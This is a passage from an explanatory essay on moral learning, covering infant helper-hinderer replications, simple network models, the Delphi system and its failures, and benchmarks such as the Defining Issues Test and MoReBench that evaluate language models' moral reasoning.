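In *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, Ayars and Nichols (2017) found that participants needed only one violation to conclude that a rule was about acts. In the mud example, one violation favours the narrow rule by only 2 to 1, or about 67%, so participants who were confident after a single example had probably expected a narrow rule from the start. This seems to support nativism, but Ayars and Nichols suggest that people may have learned to expect rules about acts, because most of the rules they meet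 in life are of that kind.

The philosopher Nelson Goodman called this kind of expectation an overhypothesis. A person who has emptied several bags of marbles and found only one colour in each needs to see just one marble from the next bag to guess the colour of the rest. If people learn the bias about rules from experience in this way, those who grew up with rules about outcomes should have the opposite bias. An innate bias should be harder to reverse.

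*Rational rules* (Nichols, 2021) extends the approach to other parts of morality, such as the belief that whatever the rules don't forbid is allowed. This is a serious alternative to nativism, but it assumes a learner who can already think of both rules. The girl at the nursery has to understand the difference between bringing mud in and leaving it there before she can weigh the evidence for each rule, and the calculation doesn't explain how she came to understand it. She may have learned it from ordinary life, because the difference between causing and allowing also matters outside morality, as when milk is spilt. Guarini's networks didn't have to learn this difference, since he gave "kills" and "allows to die" separate codes.

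Neural networks don't follow the size principle automatically. If a trainer shows a simple classifier only violations, it can reduce its error to zero most quickly by classifying everything as a violation. It also needs examples of permitted acts, or a built-in preference for narrow rules. A child who learned rules only from scoldings would need something similar.

### Babies and helpful puppets

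Researchers have also looked for innate moral knowledge by testing babies, who have had very little time to learn. In 2007 Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom showed babies a wooden climber with eyes, which tried and failed to get up a hill. One character pushed it up from behind, and another pushed it down. When an experimenter offered the babies both characters, all 12 of the six-month-olds and 14 of the 16 ten-month-olds reached for the helper. If the six-month-olds had chosen at random, the chance of all 12 picking the helper would have been 1 in 4,096 (2¹²).

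Some psychologists took results like this as evidence of a "moral core", a basic ability to evaluate how people treat each other that appears in infancy. But Woo (2023) notes in *Infants and toddlers leverage their understanding of action goals to evaluate agents* that the climber jumped excitedly after the helper pushed it up. The babies may have liked the helper because they associated it with what looked like joy. In a later study, the climber jumped after being pushed down instead, and babies tended to prefer the character that had pushed it down.

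Other laboratories had mixed success in repeating the original result, so a large collaboration called ManyBabies tried to settle the matter with a plan published in advance and the same procedure in every laboratory. *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (2025) reports that 37 laboratories on five continents tested 1,018 babies, of whom 567, aged between five and a half and ten and a half months, were included in the analysis. Of the babies who watched the climber, 49.34% chose the helper. Another group watched the characters push an inanimate object, and 55.85% of those babies chose the character that pushed it up. Neither figure differed significantly from chance.

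If about half of the 567 babies saw each version, chance alone would usually produce a result within six percentage points of 50%. The collaboration could therefore have missed a slight preference for helpers, but it is very unlikely to have missed one as strong as in 2007, when 26 of 28 babies (93%) chose the helper. It concluded that the preference is weaker than earlier studies suggested, develops later or doesn't exist. This result covers only the hill experiment, and psychologists have tested babies' reactions to helping, fairness and aggression in other ways. *A sociomoral quarrel*, a critique of this whole line of research, finds problems with replication or interpretation throughout. It dates the first clear moral behaviour to between 18 and 24 months, when children start to recognise that other people have feelings separate from their own.

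The replication removes one of the best-known arguments for innate moral knowledge, but it doesn't refute nativism. Innate traits can appear long after birth, as beards and adult teeth do, so a moral ability could be innate and not appear until age two. Nor would a firm preference at six months have proved that the preference was innate, because by then a baby has had months of people picking her up, feeding her and smiling at her.

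### A network in place of the baby

In *Moral masters or moral apprentices?*, Benton and Lapan (2022) address whether half a year of ordinary experience could produce a preference for helpers. They give a connectionist account of how babies who can't yet talk evaluate others. Developmental researchers have similarly used networks to model how babies learn that people can make each other act from a distance, whereas an object has to touch another to move it.

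The delta rule is enough to show how such an explanation could work. Suppose a unit has two inputs. One is active when somebody moves another creature towards the place it was trying to reach, and the other when somebody blocks its way. The target is 1 if a smile follows and −1 if crying follows. A baby sees her father lift her brother onto a chair, and her brother smiles. She sees her brother shut the dog out of the kitchen, and the dog whines. With a learning rate of 0.5, three episodes that end in smiles raise the first weight from 0 to 0.875, and three that end in crying lower the second from 0 to −0.875. When the unit first receives the hill scene, its output is positive for the helper and negative for the hinderer, although nothing in it stands for "good" or "ought".

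This unit would also respond to a jumping climber much as the babies in the later study did, because the second weight rises if a few displays of joy follow the hinderer's pushes. The example is far simpler than a real model of infancy, but it shows that a preference for helpers needn't come from any moral knowledge.

A network that matches babies' behaviour can't show how babies produce it, because a nativist could write a short program with a built-in preference for helpers that chose the helper just as reliably. Psychologists would need to find a situation in which the network and the program predict different choices, and then test real babies. The inputs in the example are also a problem, because one already detects whether a creature is getting where it wants to go, which is a large part of what a baby has to work out from moving shapes. The programmer also decides how often smiles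 follow help, and only recordings from real homes could show whether that frequency is realistic.

If most babies don't prefer the helper on the hill, then any model that reliably produces that preference, neural network or not, is a poor model of babies.

### Models of what is good and bad for people

Associating acts with smiles is a very limited kind of moral learning. Railton thinks experience can produce something much richer, which he calls an evaluative model. Like a causal model, it represents what leads to what, but it also represents how good or bad the results are.

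He starts with evidence that even rats do more than repeat whatever last earned them food. A rat that explores a maze forms a map of it in its brain, and parts of that map don't depend on where the rat is or which way it is facing. At a junction, activity in the map runs briefly ahead down each path, as if the rat were trying them out. While the rat rests, the activity covers routes it has rarely taken, and sometimes begins to form short cuts it has never taken. Rats also combine their maps with what they have learned about risk and reward.

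Railton argues that babies form similar models of people. A baby could learn only "this man is rough with me", which is like a rat learning to turn left. Or she could learn "this man is rough with others", which doesn't depend on her own position and would help her predict how he will treat the next person. Railton calls this second kind of representation "non-perspectival" and thinks babies have it. It is impartial, which is one of the features he looks for in moral thinking, and a child can acquire it just by trying to understand the people around her. He says general abilities to simulate causes and other people's feelings are enough, without an innate moral faculty.

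Railton's account explains how people learn to predict others' feelings better than it explains why they care about them. A successful bully also needs an accurate, non-perspectival model of what upsets people. Railton takes his answer from David Hume, who thought that when we imagine another person's situation, we come to share their feelings, so their suffering matters to us directly. This may be true of most people. But then the account depends heavily on a tendency to be moved by what we imagine, and that tendency may itself be innate. Railton could accept this, since sympathy is a disposition and not a moral principle, and Hume too thought that people discover the difference between virtue and vice without innate principles. A neural network would still need some way to acquire that disposition.

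### What adults learn from outcomes

If people build evaluative models from experience, the outcome of one moral decision should affect how they make the next. The psychologists Maximilian Maier, Vanessa Cheung and Falk Lieder tested this in 2023 with adults who faced dilemmas between following a moral rule and choosing the option with the best balance of costs and benefits. Participants saw the consequences of their choices. *Moral decision-making 'on the fly'* (2025) reports that they came to rely on whichever approach, following rules or weighing costs and benefits, had led to good outcomes.

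The participants did learn from experience, and what they learned was as general as how to approach a dilemma. However, they could already tell a good outcome from a bad one. They learned which strategy served ends they already had, so the experiment doesn't show where those ends came from. The same question applies to agents trained on rewards.

*Moral decision-making 'on the fly'* describes two further experiments, in which adults learned rules that no moral tradition contains. In the first, 130 participants with an average age of 53 imagined that kidnappers were holding two groups of strangers and would kill whichever group the participant didn't save. Each group appeared as the face of a die, with silhouettes of people inside the spots. Both dice always showed the same number of people, but one had more spots with fewer people in each. The correct choice was always the die with more spots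 for some participants, and always the die with fewer for others. Participants had to work out the rule from the words "correct" and "incorrect" over 30 trials.

Most participants learned their rule. In both groups, the average score was more than three standard deviations above chance, and participants kept using their rule for another 20 trials without feedback. A control group that never received feedback tended to choose the die with more spots, so people may have found one of the rules more natural than the other.

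In the second experiment, the two dice could show different numbers of people. Participants followed the rule they had learned if it saved more lives, but tended to abandon it and save the larger group if it saved fewer. The experimenters see this as evidence that people's moral preferences are flexible. It could also mean that participants never thought of the rule as moral, and treated it as a puzzle until lives depended on the answer.

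Nothing in the first 30 trials would have led a neural network trained only on them to abandon the rule. The number of people never differed between the dice in those trials, so the network couldn't have learned that it mattered. The participants already cared about the number of people before the experiment, but they had lived for some fifty years, so nobody could say how much of that concern was innate.

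### What a network needs before it starts

Nativists and their critics agree that learning can't start from nothing. Railton himself says the answer to "nature or nurture" is always both, because every learner needs some unlearned dispositions and starting assumptions.

The reason is partly mathematical. Suppose a network classifies acts by three yes-or-no features: whether the act harms someone, whether that person consented and whether the harm was intended. There are 2³ = 8 kinds of act. If a trainer labels five of them, the other three can be labelled right or wrong in 2³ = 8 ways, all of which fit the training examples. With 20 features there are more than a million kinds of act, and nobody could label them all. The examples don't determine the labels for the rest, so something in the learner has to favour some ways of labelling them over others.

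In a network, this preference comes from its design. The programmer chooses the units and layers, the starting weights, the learning rule and how cases are represented. These choices can determine what the network can learn. For example, a network without a hidden layer fails to learn that one treat between two children is unfair. None of these choices is a moral principle, though a programmer who agreed with Mikhail could build one in. She could also use simulated evolution to set the starting weights, which would be closer to how children got whatever moral knowledge they are born with.

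The network also needs some measure of error, and this part of its starting point does affect the morality it learns. A child seems to be born with some responses, such as crying when another baby cries, that can help her notice when things are going badly for other people. A network has only the target or reward its trainers choose. If it is trained to match people's verdicts, it learns their mistakes too, but if it is trained on whether the people affected end up better or worse off, it could in principle discover that some of those verdicts were mistaken.

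## How well do networks trained on human text judge moral cases?

Guarini labelled the cases for his networks himself. A language model starts without such labels, and its moral verdicts are at first a by-product of predicting the next word.

Suppose the training text reads "He read her diary without asking, and she felt", and the next word is "betrayed". If the model gave "betrayed" a probability of 10%, its error on that word is −ln 0.1, or about 2.3. If it gave 50%, the error is about 0.7. Training changes the model's weights to reduce the total error over the text. A model that links reading someone's diary with feeling betrayed makes better predictions than one that doesn't, even though nobody has labelled the act as wrong. When a user later types "Reading a friend's diary without asking is", the most likely next words express a moral judgment.

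A network's moral verdict depends on what people write, which isn't always what they think. Few people write that it's wrong to burn down a hospital, but people on forums argue for days about who should pay for a wedding. The text also contains boasts and excuses, and the model is trained to predict those too. Further training on labelled judgements makes one kind of answer more likely than the others.

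### Delphi

Delphi was an early large experiment with such labels. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues described how they built it in *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021) and published a revised account four years later. The public sent Delphi's online demo more than four million queries. Colin Allen criticised Delphi for learning only from the bottom up.

Delphi's training had three stages. The first trained T5, a Google language model with 11 billion parameters, on text. The second taught it to answer common-sense questions, because a network can't judge whether it's all right to let a child touch an electric socket with a coin unless it has learned that live wires are dangerous. The third trained it on the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of 1.7 million moral judgements. Delphi takes a short description, such as "helping a friend spread fake news", and returns a short verdict, such as "it's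 bad".

Nearly nine tenths of the Norm Bank comes from Social Chemistry, one of the four older datasets it combines. The situations in Social Chemistry come from an advice column, a set of short stories and two Reddit forums, including one where people ask strangers whether they have behaved badly. Crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online, wrote rules of thumb for these situations, for example that it's rude to run the blender at 5am. Where the older datasets recorded who the crowdworkers were, most were educated, white and American.

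The collection is less varied than its size of 1.7 million suggests. Jiang and colleagues turned the roughly 292,000 rules of thumb in Social Chemistry into about 1.45 million examples by adding details of the situation, rephrasing statements as questions and reversing judgements. Each rule therefore appears about five times on average, in different forms.

In *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) tested Delphi on 1,000 examples that it hadn't trained on. Three crowdworkers judged whether each answer was plausible, and the majority decided. Delphi scored 92.8%. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, scored 60.2%, or 82.8% when its prompt included worked examples. GPT-4 scored 79.5% without examples.

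Jiang and colleagues conclude that general training on text, even with the usual further training to suit human preferences, doesn't fully equip a model to predict moral judgements. But their comparison gave Delphi an advantage, because it had trained on almost 1.4 million examples in the same style as the test. A few worked examples raised GPT-3's score by more than 22 percentage points, so many of its errors probably had more to do with the expected form of the answer than with morality. GPT-4's score is also weak evidence about what a general model can do in 2026, because GPT-4 dates from early 2023 and companies have released several generations of more capable models since.

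Delphi was right 86.9% of the time when trained on only 0.1% of the labelled examples, or about 1,400, and 93.2% of the time when trained on all of them. A thousand times as many labels roughly halved the error rate, from 13.1% to 6.8%, but most of the ability must have come from the earlier training on text and common-sense questions. The first thousand or so labels seem mainly to have taught the network which kind of answer was wanted.

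Delphi also handled changes of context well. It answered "it's wrong" for killing a bear, "it's okay" for killing a bear to save a child, and "it's wrong" for killing a bear to please a child. Jiang and colleagues wrote 259 situations with such added details. When a detail made people judge an act more or less harshly, Delphi's verdict always moved in the same direction. It matched people's judgments in both the direction and the size of the change 74.5% of the time.

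Training on complicated cases helped. A version trained on a mixture of simple acts ("speaking") and elaborated ones ("speaking loudly in a library") scored 89.7%, compared with 87.1% for a version trained on seven times as many examples, all of them simple acts.

### Where Delphi failed

The psychologist Joseph Austerweil asked Delphi whether he should kill one person to save another, and it answered no. The University of Wisconsin-Madison's *Can a Machine Learn Morality?* reports that the answer changed to yes when the killing would save 100 people, and back to no when it would save 101. Delphi also had trouble with amounts of money. In Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, it rated spending $15 on Christmas presents for one's children "reasonable", $15 million "okay", and $15 billion "wasteful".

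People disagree about whether it is right to kill one person to save 100, but almost anyone who accepts it would see that they should also accept it to save 101. Delphi processed each question separately, as Guarini's networks did, and had no mechanism for comparing its answers. Its training reduced the error on individual examples but did not penalise inconsistency between answers.

Delphi also had difficulty judging lawbreaking. According to Discover's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas*, Delphi's developers gave the example of running a red light, which drivers should never do just because they are in a hurry. An emergency might excuse it, so a fixed rule against breaking the law wouldn't solve the problem.

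Delphi's developers also tested it for prejudice. They combined 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 groups of people, which gave 8,094 statements such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi's answers contradicted the declaration in 1.3% of cases. The rate was zero for gender and sexual orientation, but about 6% for groups defined by wealth or class.

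When the statements said that people "should have" each right, the failures fell to 0.2%. The original wording is ambiguous, because "homeless people have the right to own property" can describe either what they are entitled to or how the world treats them. Some of the apparent prejudice may therefore have been an accurate description of an unfair world. The ambiguity doesn't explain all of it, since a few groups, such as North Koreans, still fared worse under the new wording.

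Jiang and colleagues tried two remedies. In the first, crowdworkers corrected Delphi's answers to about 78,000 queries from the public, many about race or gender, and the corrections became extra training data. This reduced the failure rate on the original statements from 1.3% to 0.7%.

The second remedy was the sort of hybrid Allen had asked for. The program splits a description into parts and collects Delphi's verdicts on each part and on several paraphrases. It adds verdicts from ten rules by the philosopher Bernard Gert, such as "do not kill", and marks which verdicts contradict each other. It then chooses the final verdict that fits best with the others. Its verdict on "mass genocide for greater good" is negative, so top-down rules can catch some absurd errors. But the gain was small. The hybrid did 3.7 percentage points better than Delphi on difficult questions from the public and 2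 points worse on the Norm Bank.

### Why a poll is not an ethical theory

Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022) argue in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* that higher accuracy would not have made Delphi any safer. They made this criticism in an earlier version, *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021). Their main objection is that the average of many people's judgements is no substitute for ethics.

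The arithmetic of training supports part of this. Suppose that 70% of annotators call an act rude and 30% call it okay. If the network gives "rude" a probability p, its average error is

−0.7 ln p − 0.3 ln(1 − p)

When labelers split 70–30 on a case, a network that gives the majority answer probability p has an expected cross-entropy loss of about 0.76 if p is 0.9 and about 0.61 if p is 0.7, which is the minimum. A perfectly trained network would therefore reproduce the 70–30 split. As Talat and colleagues point out, such a network can at best imitate a poll of the people who supplied the labels, taken at the time they supplied them.

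They also argue that such a model is bound to be inconsistent if one treats it as an ethical system. This can happen even when every annotator is consistent. For example, suppose three people agree that posting a friend's photo is wrong if, and only if, it harms her and she hasn't consented. The first thinks it harmed her and she hadn't consented, so it was wrong. The second thinks it harmed her but she had consented, and the third thinks she hadn't consented but came to no harm, so both consider it fine. By majority vote, the photo harmed her, she hadn't consented and posting it was fine, which contradicts the principle all three share. A network that learned the majority's answer to each question would learn this contradiction.

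Talat and colleagues argue that ethics develops through debate and dissent from accepted norms. Reformers usually start in the minority, so a network like Delphi would have scored well by labeling their views wrong.

They also criticize the data. Delphi's verdict on drinking soy milk with a soy allergy was "it's bad", which is medical advice. It said "you shouldn't" about both drinking coffee while pregnant and drinking coffee as a Mormon, although the first is a question of health and the second of religious rules. The descriptions of the cases are also very short, and people sometimes choose differently when they face a dilemma in virtual reality instead of reading about it. And if someone acts on a bad verdict, nobody can hold the network responsible.

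In reply, Jiang and colleagues say Delphi only describes what people think. They released the Norm Bank without endorsing its judgements, and they accept that getting from what people think to what they ought to do would take further argument. They appeal to the philosopher John Rawls, who proposed in 1951 studying many people's judgements about many cases to find the principles behind them. In 1971 he added that general principles of justice must also correct the judgements, a method philosophers call reflective equilibrium. Jiang and colleagues say Delphi covers only the first half of this method. They also point to research that finds a good deal of moral agreement between societies.

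This is a reasonable defence of the research, because there is nothing wrong with predicting opinions. It is a weaker defence of the demo, which gave instructions such as "you shouldn't" rather than descriptions such as "most of our annotators would object". Talat and colleagues argue that a moral verdict always prescribes something, whatever its makers intend. Rawls also wanted the considered judgements of competent people, and a crowdworker paid a few cents per item may not think much about each one.

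Changing the wording would solve the first problem, but it wouldn't give Delphi a way to disagree with the people who trained it, as a child can later disagree with the adults around her.

### Agreeing with people more than people do

Fitzgerald (2024) reports in *Some Issues in Predictive Ethics Modeling* that Delphi's first version scored 98.1% when it only had to choose between two verdicts, 4.3 percentage points higher than human annotators. A network can get this result just by giving typical verdicts, so the score doesn't show that Delphi had better moral judgement than people.

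Suppose 80% of people call an act rude and 20% call it okay. Two people picked at random agree 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%, of the time. A network that always answers "rude" agrees with a random person 80% of the time. The network agrees with people more often than the average person does because it always gives the majority answer, even when the majority is wrong.

Giving typical answers may be less useful in advice, where the reader can see the reasoning. In 2025 Danica Dillion and colleagues compared advice from OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o with that in *The Ethicist*, a *New York Times* column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. Americans who read both rated the model's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct. In another part of the research, participants preferred an older GPT model's justifications for moral judgements to those of a representative sample of Americans.

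Readers' ratings measure how good advice seems, and a fluent, sympathetic answer can seem good without being right. The readers also didn't have to live with the results of following the advice. Still, the finding makes it hard to argue that language models produce only crude verdicts like Delphi's. It doesn't show whether the reasons the models give have anything to do with their verdicts.

### Changing one detail

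A high score can overstate how well a network judges moral cases if the test cases resemble the training cases. Researchers can check for this with a contrast set, which they make by altering one detail of each original test case, ideally so that the correct answer changes.

Fitzgerald made several contrast sets from Moral Stories, one of the four datasets in the Norm Bank. Each story has a social norm, a situation, an intention, an action and a consequence, and crowdworkers wrote a moral and an immoral version of the last two. He tested a classifier based on RoBERTa, a much smaller language model than Delphi's. It was right 99.55% of the time on 2,000 unaltered stories.

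He then edited 188 stories to reverse the correct verdict, often by changing only a few words. In one, a child gives her classmates cigarettes, which he changed to candy cigarettes. Accuracy fell to 51.58%. When he altered an object, as in this example, the classifier was right about only six of 23 stories.

Fitzgerald's figure of 51.58% may not be the result of guessing, even though it is close to 50%. The edits changed the correct verdict in every story, so a classifier that repeated its original verdicts would have scored close to zero. This one changed its verdict about half the time. It seems to have responded to some edits and not others, and it was correct far more often when the edit introduced a new setting (71%) than a new object (26%).

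Other edits changed only how the story described the facts. Adding a false verdict, as in "Sam behaves morally by shooting the man who took his parking space", reduced accuracy to 77%. Accuracy fell to 59% with subtler hints, such as changing "throwing away children's clothes" to "throwing away clothes that could have gone to impoverished children". Changing the characters' names or genders made no difference.

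So the classifier had learned something about morality, but also a lot about how crowdworkers write moral and immoral stories. The consequences described in the stories probably helped it. If the immoral version usually ends with somebody in tears, a network can get the verdict right without understanding what the person did. The 99.55% score therefore greatly overstated the classifier's moral competence.

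The experiment has limits. Fitzgerald wrote the edits and decided the new verdicts himself, and people might disagree with some of them. He also didn't test Delphi, which did much better on the 259 situations its developers wrote. But Austerweil's questions work like a tiny contrast set, and Delphi failed on them when a single digit changed.

### Looking inside

Guarini trained his network on moral verdicts, then found a direction in its hidden layer that separated permissible acts from impermissible ones. In 2022, Patrick Schramowski and colleagues reported on their search for a similar direction in a language model that had not been trained on moral labels.

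Schramowski and colleagues recorded a language model's activity patterns for phrases about simple acts and calculated the direction in which the patterns varied most. In an invented example, a layer with two units has the patterns (3, 1) for "help people", (3, −1) for "thank people", (−3, 1) for "rob people" and (−3, −1) for "insult people". These patterns differ far more in the first number than in the second, so the main direction is horizontal, with the good acts at one end and the bad ones at the other. A new phrase, "cheat people", at (−2, 1), scores −2, its position along that direction. In the real model, they found that the main direction also ran roughly from what people should do to what they shouldn't, and they called it the "moral direction". Jiang and colleagues accept this work as evidence that a model can learn some moral sense from text alone.

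A direction of this kind might track something simpler than morality. Robbing and insulting are unpleasant as well as wrong, so the same four phrases would also fit a scale from pleasant to unpleasant. A better test would use phrases that separate the two, such as "have a tooth pulled", which is unpleasant but not wrong, and "accept a generous bribe", which is pleasant but wrong. A network might also represent a distinction without using it. To check whether the network uses it, researchers can shift the activity along the direction and see whether the verdict changes.

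Even if the direction passes both tests, it is much simpler than Churchland's moral space, which has separate regions for different vices. Someone who knows only that an act scores −2 doesn't know what kind of wrong it is, so they can't decide whether to demand an apology or call the police.

In *MoralNet*, Lauer, Drożdż and colleagues (2025) trained an image network to sort photographs into ten categories, such as care, harm, loyalty and betrayal. It classified 27.4% of 589 new photographs correctly, compared with 23.6% for a simpler program that used only the objects in each picture. The difference is about 22 photographs, which could easily be luck. The network's activity also correlated at 0.19 with activity in the visual cortex of people looking at some of the same pictures, but both may simply respond to things like guns and hugs. The results, which Lauer and colleagues call preliminary,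 are so far weak evidence that a network can recognize what matters morally in a picture without a description in words.

### Whose morality?

Delphi's verdicts mostly reflect the morality of the people who labelled its data, and its score of 92.8% can't show this bias. The crowdworkers who checked its answers came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, as did the labellers. Jiang and colleagues didn't record the checkers' backgrounds, but the two groups were probably similar. A network that had learned nothing about the moral views of other kinds of people could therefore still have scored very well.

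Delphi had learned a little about how norms differ between countries. It judged greeting someone with a kiss on the cheek "normal" in France and "rude" in Vietnam. But it also judged eating with the left hand "normal" in India and Sri Lanka, where many people find it unclean and offensive. Jiang and colleagues describe this as falling back on a default judgement. They also cite 2023 research that found Delphi's judgements agreed less with those of people from some other cultures, including those in non-English-speaking countries.

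The bias comes from both the labels and the situations being labeled, and more labels would correct only the first source. Crowdworkers in Sri Lanka could easily label eating with the left hand as rude. But the situations came largely from English-language forums and an American advice column, so nobody would have asked the crowdworkers about problems that don't come up in those sources. The researchers who questioned Iranian children had to write new items for the same reason.

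Jiang and colleagues suggest that the method could adapt to different cultures. Researchers could collect judgements within one country or language at a time and train a separate network for each. This would make the label "wrong" more accurate locally, but a national majority can be as unfair to a minority as an American majority is to Sri Lankans. Separate networks also leave open which one a Sri Lankan living in Ohio should consult. Jiang and colleagues think that society as a whole, not researchers, should decide whether moral machines follow local beliefs or universal standards.

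## Do language models reason morally or reproduce the form of moral reasoning?

Delphi gave a verdict of a few words and no reasons. If someone asks a present-day chatbot whether to report a friend who cheated in an exam, it usually writes several paragraphs that weigh loyalty against fairness, consider the other students and end with a recommendation. This has the form of moral reasoning, but the model was trained on a huge number of similar answers, so it might reproduce that form without actually weighing anything.

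### What a good answer proves

A good answer to a famous dilemma is weak evidence that a language model reasons morally. Textbooks and student essays have discussed the Heinz dilemma for decades, so a model that can't weigh moral considerations could still assemble a good answer from what other people wrote. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model that reasons gives a good answer 95% of the time, and one that only imitates does so 90% of the time. A reader who thought the two equally likely should, after one good answer, be 95/(95 + 90), or about 51%, confident that the model reasons. If the case were so unusual that an imitator would answer it well only 30% of the time, her confidence should instead be 95/(95 + 30), or 76%.

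A model can also imitate a style of moral advice on a dilemma that was not in its training data, because some advice is reasonable for most personal dilemmas, such as "acknowledge both sides, think about everyone affected and have an honest conversation."

Julia Haas and colleagues call this question the "facsimile problem" in a roadmap for evaluating moral competence, published in *Nature* in 2026. According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), they start from Chomsky's distinction between competence, what a speaker knows, and performance, how the speaker uses that knowledge. Psychologists often explain people's performance by their competence, but Haas and colleagues think inferring competence from a language model's performance is unsafe. Joshua May, a philosopher who worked on the roadmap with researchers from Google DeepMind and several universities, told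 his university's news service, UAB Reporter (2026), that "you can perform well but not understand."

The roadmap recommends testing models on new cases in which the familiar answer is wrong, to rule out imitation. One case involves artificial insemination and very unusual family relationships. A model that had only learned to associate such relationships with incest might condemn the arrangement even if no incest had occurred. Tests designed for people are less useful because their questions, and experts' comments on them, are widely available online.

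Moral cases also contain many details, only some of which matter. Lying to one's spouse is usually wrong, but not when it keeps a surprise party secret, and the day of the week makes no difference. Haas and colleagues therefore propose test cases with replaceable details. A case with three morally relevant details and three irrelevant ones, each with two possible values, has 2⁶ = 64 versions, made up of eight sets of moral facts that are each told in eight ways. A competent model should give the same verdict on all eight tellings of the same moral facts. Even if the training text contained the original case, it would be only one of the 64 versions.

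No test design can remove disagreement between cultures. Haas and colleagues suggest that writing evaluations for particular cultures may require a joint global effort. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* describes a related problem within a single model, which can produce answers from several incompatible moral perspectives. If it gives one user a utilitarian argument and the next a Kantian one, it isn't clear which view, if either, a tester should treat as the model's own.

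May doesn't believe that current models have moral competence, though he thinks future ones might. He also says that nobody yet has the tests to establish moral competence, so his doubt comes more from missing evidence than from models failing a decisive test.

### Measuring a chatbot's moral stage

Some researchers have tested language models with the Defining Issues Test, which James Rest published in 1979 to measure people's moral development along the lines of Kohlberg's stages. As described in *Do Moral Judgment and Reasoning Capability of LLMs Change with Language?* (2024), a respondent reads a dilemma, says what the person in it should do, then reads 12 statements about what might matter and ranks the four most important. In one dilemma, a programmer called Timmy must choose between fixing a bug and attending a friend's wedding. One statement is about whether he will lose his job if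 he doesn't fix the bug, and another is about whether he should follow his conscience and be loyal to his friend.

Each statement belongs to one of Kohlberg's stages. In the usual scoring, the four top-ranked statements get 4, 3, 2 and 1 points, and the main score is the share of those points that goes to postconventional statements, those at Kohlberg's highest level. If postconventional statements rank first and third, they get 4 + 2 = 6 of the 10 points, for a score of 60% on that dilemma. If three of the 12 statements are postconventional, someone who ranks all 12 at random will average 25%.

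Tanmay, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Probing the Moral Development of Large Language Models through Defining Issues Test*, reported that GPT-3 did no better than random ranking. ChatGPT, GPT-4 and two other chatbots did about as well as adults, and GPT-4's postconventional score matched a typical graduate student's. The models did better on some dilemmas than others. *Potential Benefits of Employing Large Language Models in Research in Moral Education* (2023) describes a smaller trial with a simplified test, in which ChatGPT's answers resembled undergraduates' answers.

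A high score may reflect learned wording because the respondent only has to choose from statements that somebody else wrote. A person who prefers a statement about the basis of law to one about getting fired probably understands both. But a language model has trained on text in which words like "conscience", "justice" and "rights" appear in admired moral arguments, and worries about getting caught appear in selfish ones. It could rank the statements by these associations alone. Rest included some statements that sound lofty but mean nothing, to detect people who choose by style. This check would detect a model that prefers any lofty sentence, but not one that has learned which lofty sentences people actually use. The training text also contains many explanations of Kohlberg's stages, including which answers count as advanced.

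The rise from GPT-3 to GPT-4 does not show moral development either. Kohlberg's evidence for his stages came from following the same boys for twenty years, whereas GPT-3 and GPT-4 are different networks. A comparable study would test one network repeatedly during its training and check whether the reasons it gives change in the same order as children's.

### Grading the argument

Later research has focused on the arguments that models write. *Beyond Ethical Alignment* (Galatolo, Rappuoli and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers can't credit a model with the ability to reason until they have directly evaluated its chains of reasoning.

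The most ambitious attempt to do this is *MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 1,000 moral dilemmas. Experts in moral philosophy, 53 in total and nearly two thirds with doctorates, wrote 23,018 criteria for good reasoning about the dilemmas, and a second expert reviewed each set. Some dilemmas are everyday ones, such as whether to eat an unappetising meal that a friend has cooked. In others, an AI system must decide what to do, such as whether to bend reporting rules to get scarce medicine to sick children.

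Each criterion describes one thing that a response should include or avoid, such as mentioning a person the decision would affect. Its weight ranges from −3 for a critical fault to +3 for a critical merit. A language model judges whether the response meets each criterion.

The benchmark is meant to reward good reasoning whatever its conclusion. To check this, two groups of experts wrote arguments of about 500 words for opposite conclusions in 30 cases. The best arguments averaged 0.53 out of 1 for one side and 0.55 for the other, which is not a significant difference. So even a good short argument by a philosopher leaves out much of what the criteria require.

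Chiu and colleagues then tested 14 "reasoning models", which write a thinking trace before their final answer. On average, the traces met 81% of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice, but only 48% of those about weighing considerations against one another. (These figures come from the paper's table; its text gives somewhat lower averages.) Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro met 27% of the criteria about weighing, and a large Qwen3 model from Alibaba met 65%. One trace from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 clearly had the form of moral reasoning without the substance. It stated that the model should provide a balanced analysis using several ethical frameworks, but went no further towards a solution.

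The scores correlated only weakly with general ability, with coefficients from −0.25 to 0.22 across tests of mathematics, programming, general knowledge and user preference. But with only 14 models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.53 to be statistically significant, so the study could have missed a moderate relationship. In several model families, a smaller model did better than the largest one. Chiu and colleagues suspect that smaller models write out more of their steps, which gives the judge more to credit. When they corrected for length, the largest model came first in most families.

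Zhu and Lazar (2026) argue in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* that the benchmark made models look worse than they are. The philosophers had written lists of criteria, whereas the models had written essays, and an essay doesn't need to mention everything its writer knows. So they asked models to write lists of criteria too. For 100 dilemmas, the lists by three leading models captured 84% to 89% of what was in the philosophers' lists.

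They also found that many of the philosophers' criteria were more specific than the benchmark's instructions allowed. GPT-5.4 proposed new wording for these criteria and Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed it. The two models changed 44% of the criteria, and the average score of 13 models then rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

This shows that the original scores understated what models can do, but it isn't strong evidence that they reason well. Mistral 7B, a small model from 2023, captured 86% of the philosophers' points in its lists, more than Gemini 2.5 Pro, although its essays scored only 54. Listing considerations therefore seems easy, perhaps partly because a longer list has more chances of including the right ones. After the rewriting, a Google model with 4 billion parameters scored 89, about the same as the leading models, so the revised test may be too easy to distinguish good reasoning from mediocre.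 Language models also wrote, reviewed and judged the new criteria, and could share preferences about what a good answer looks like.

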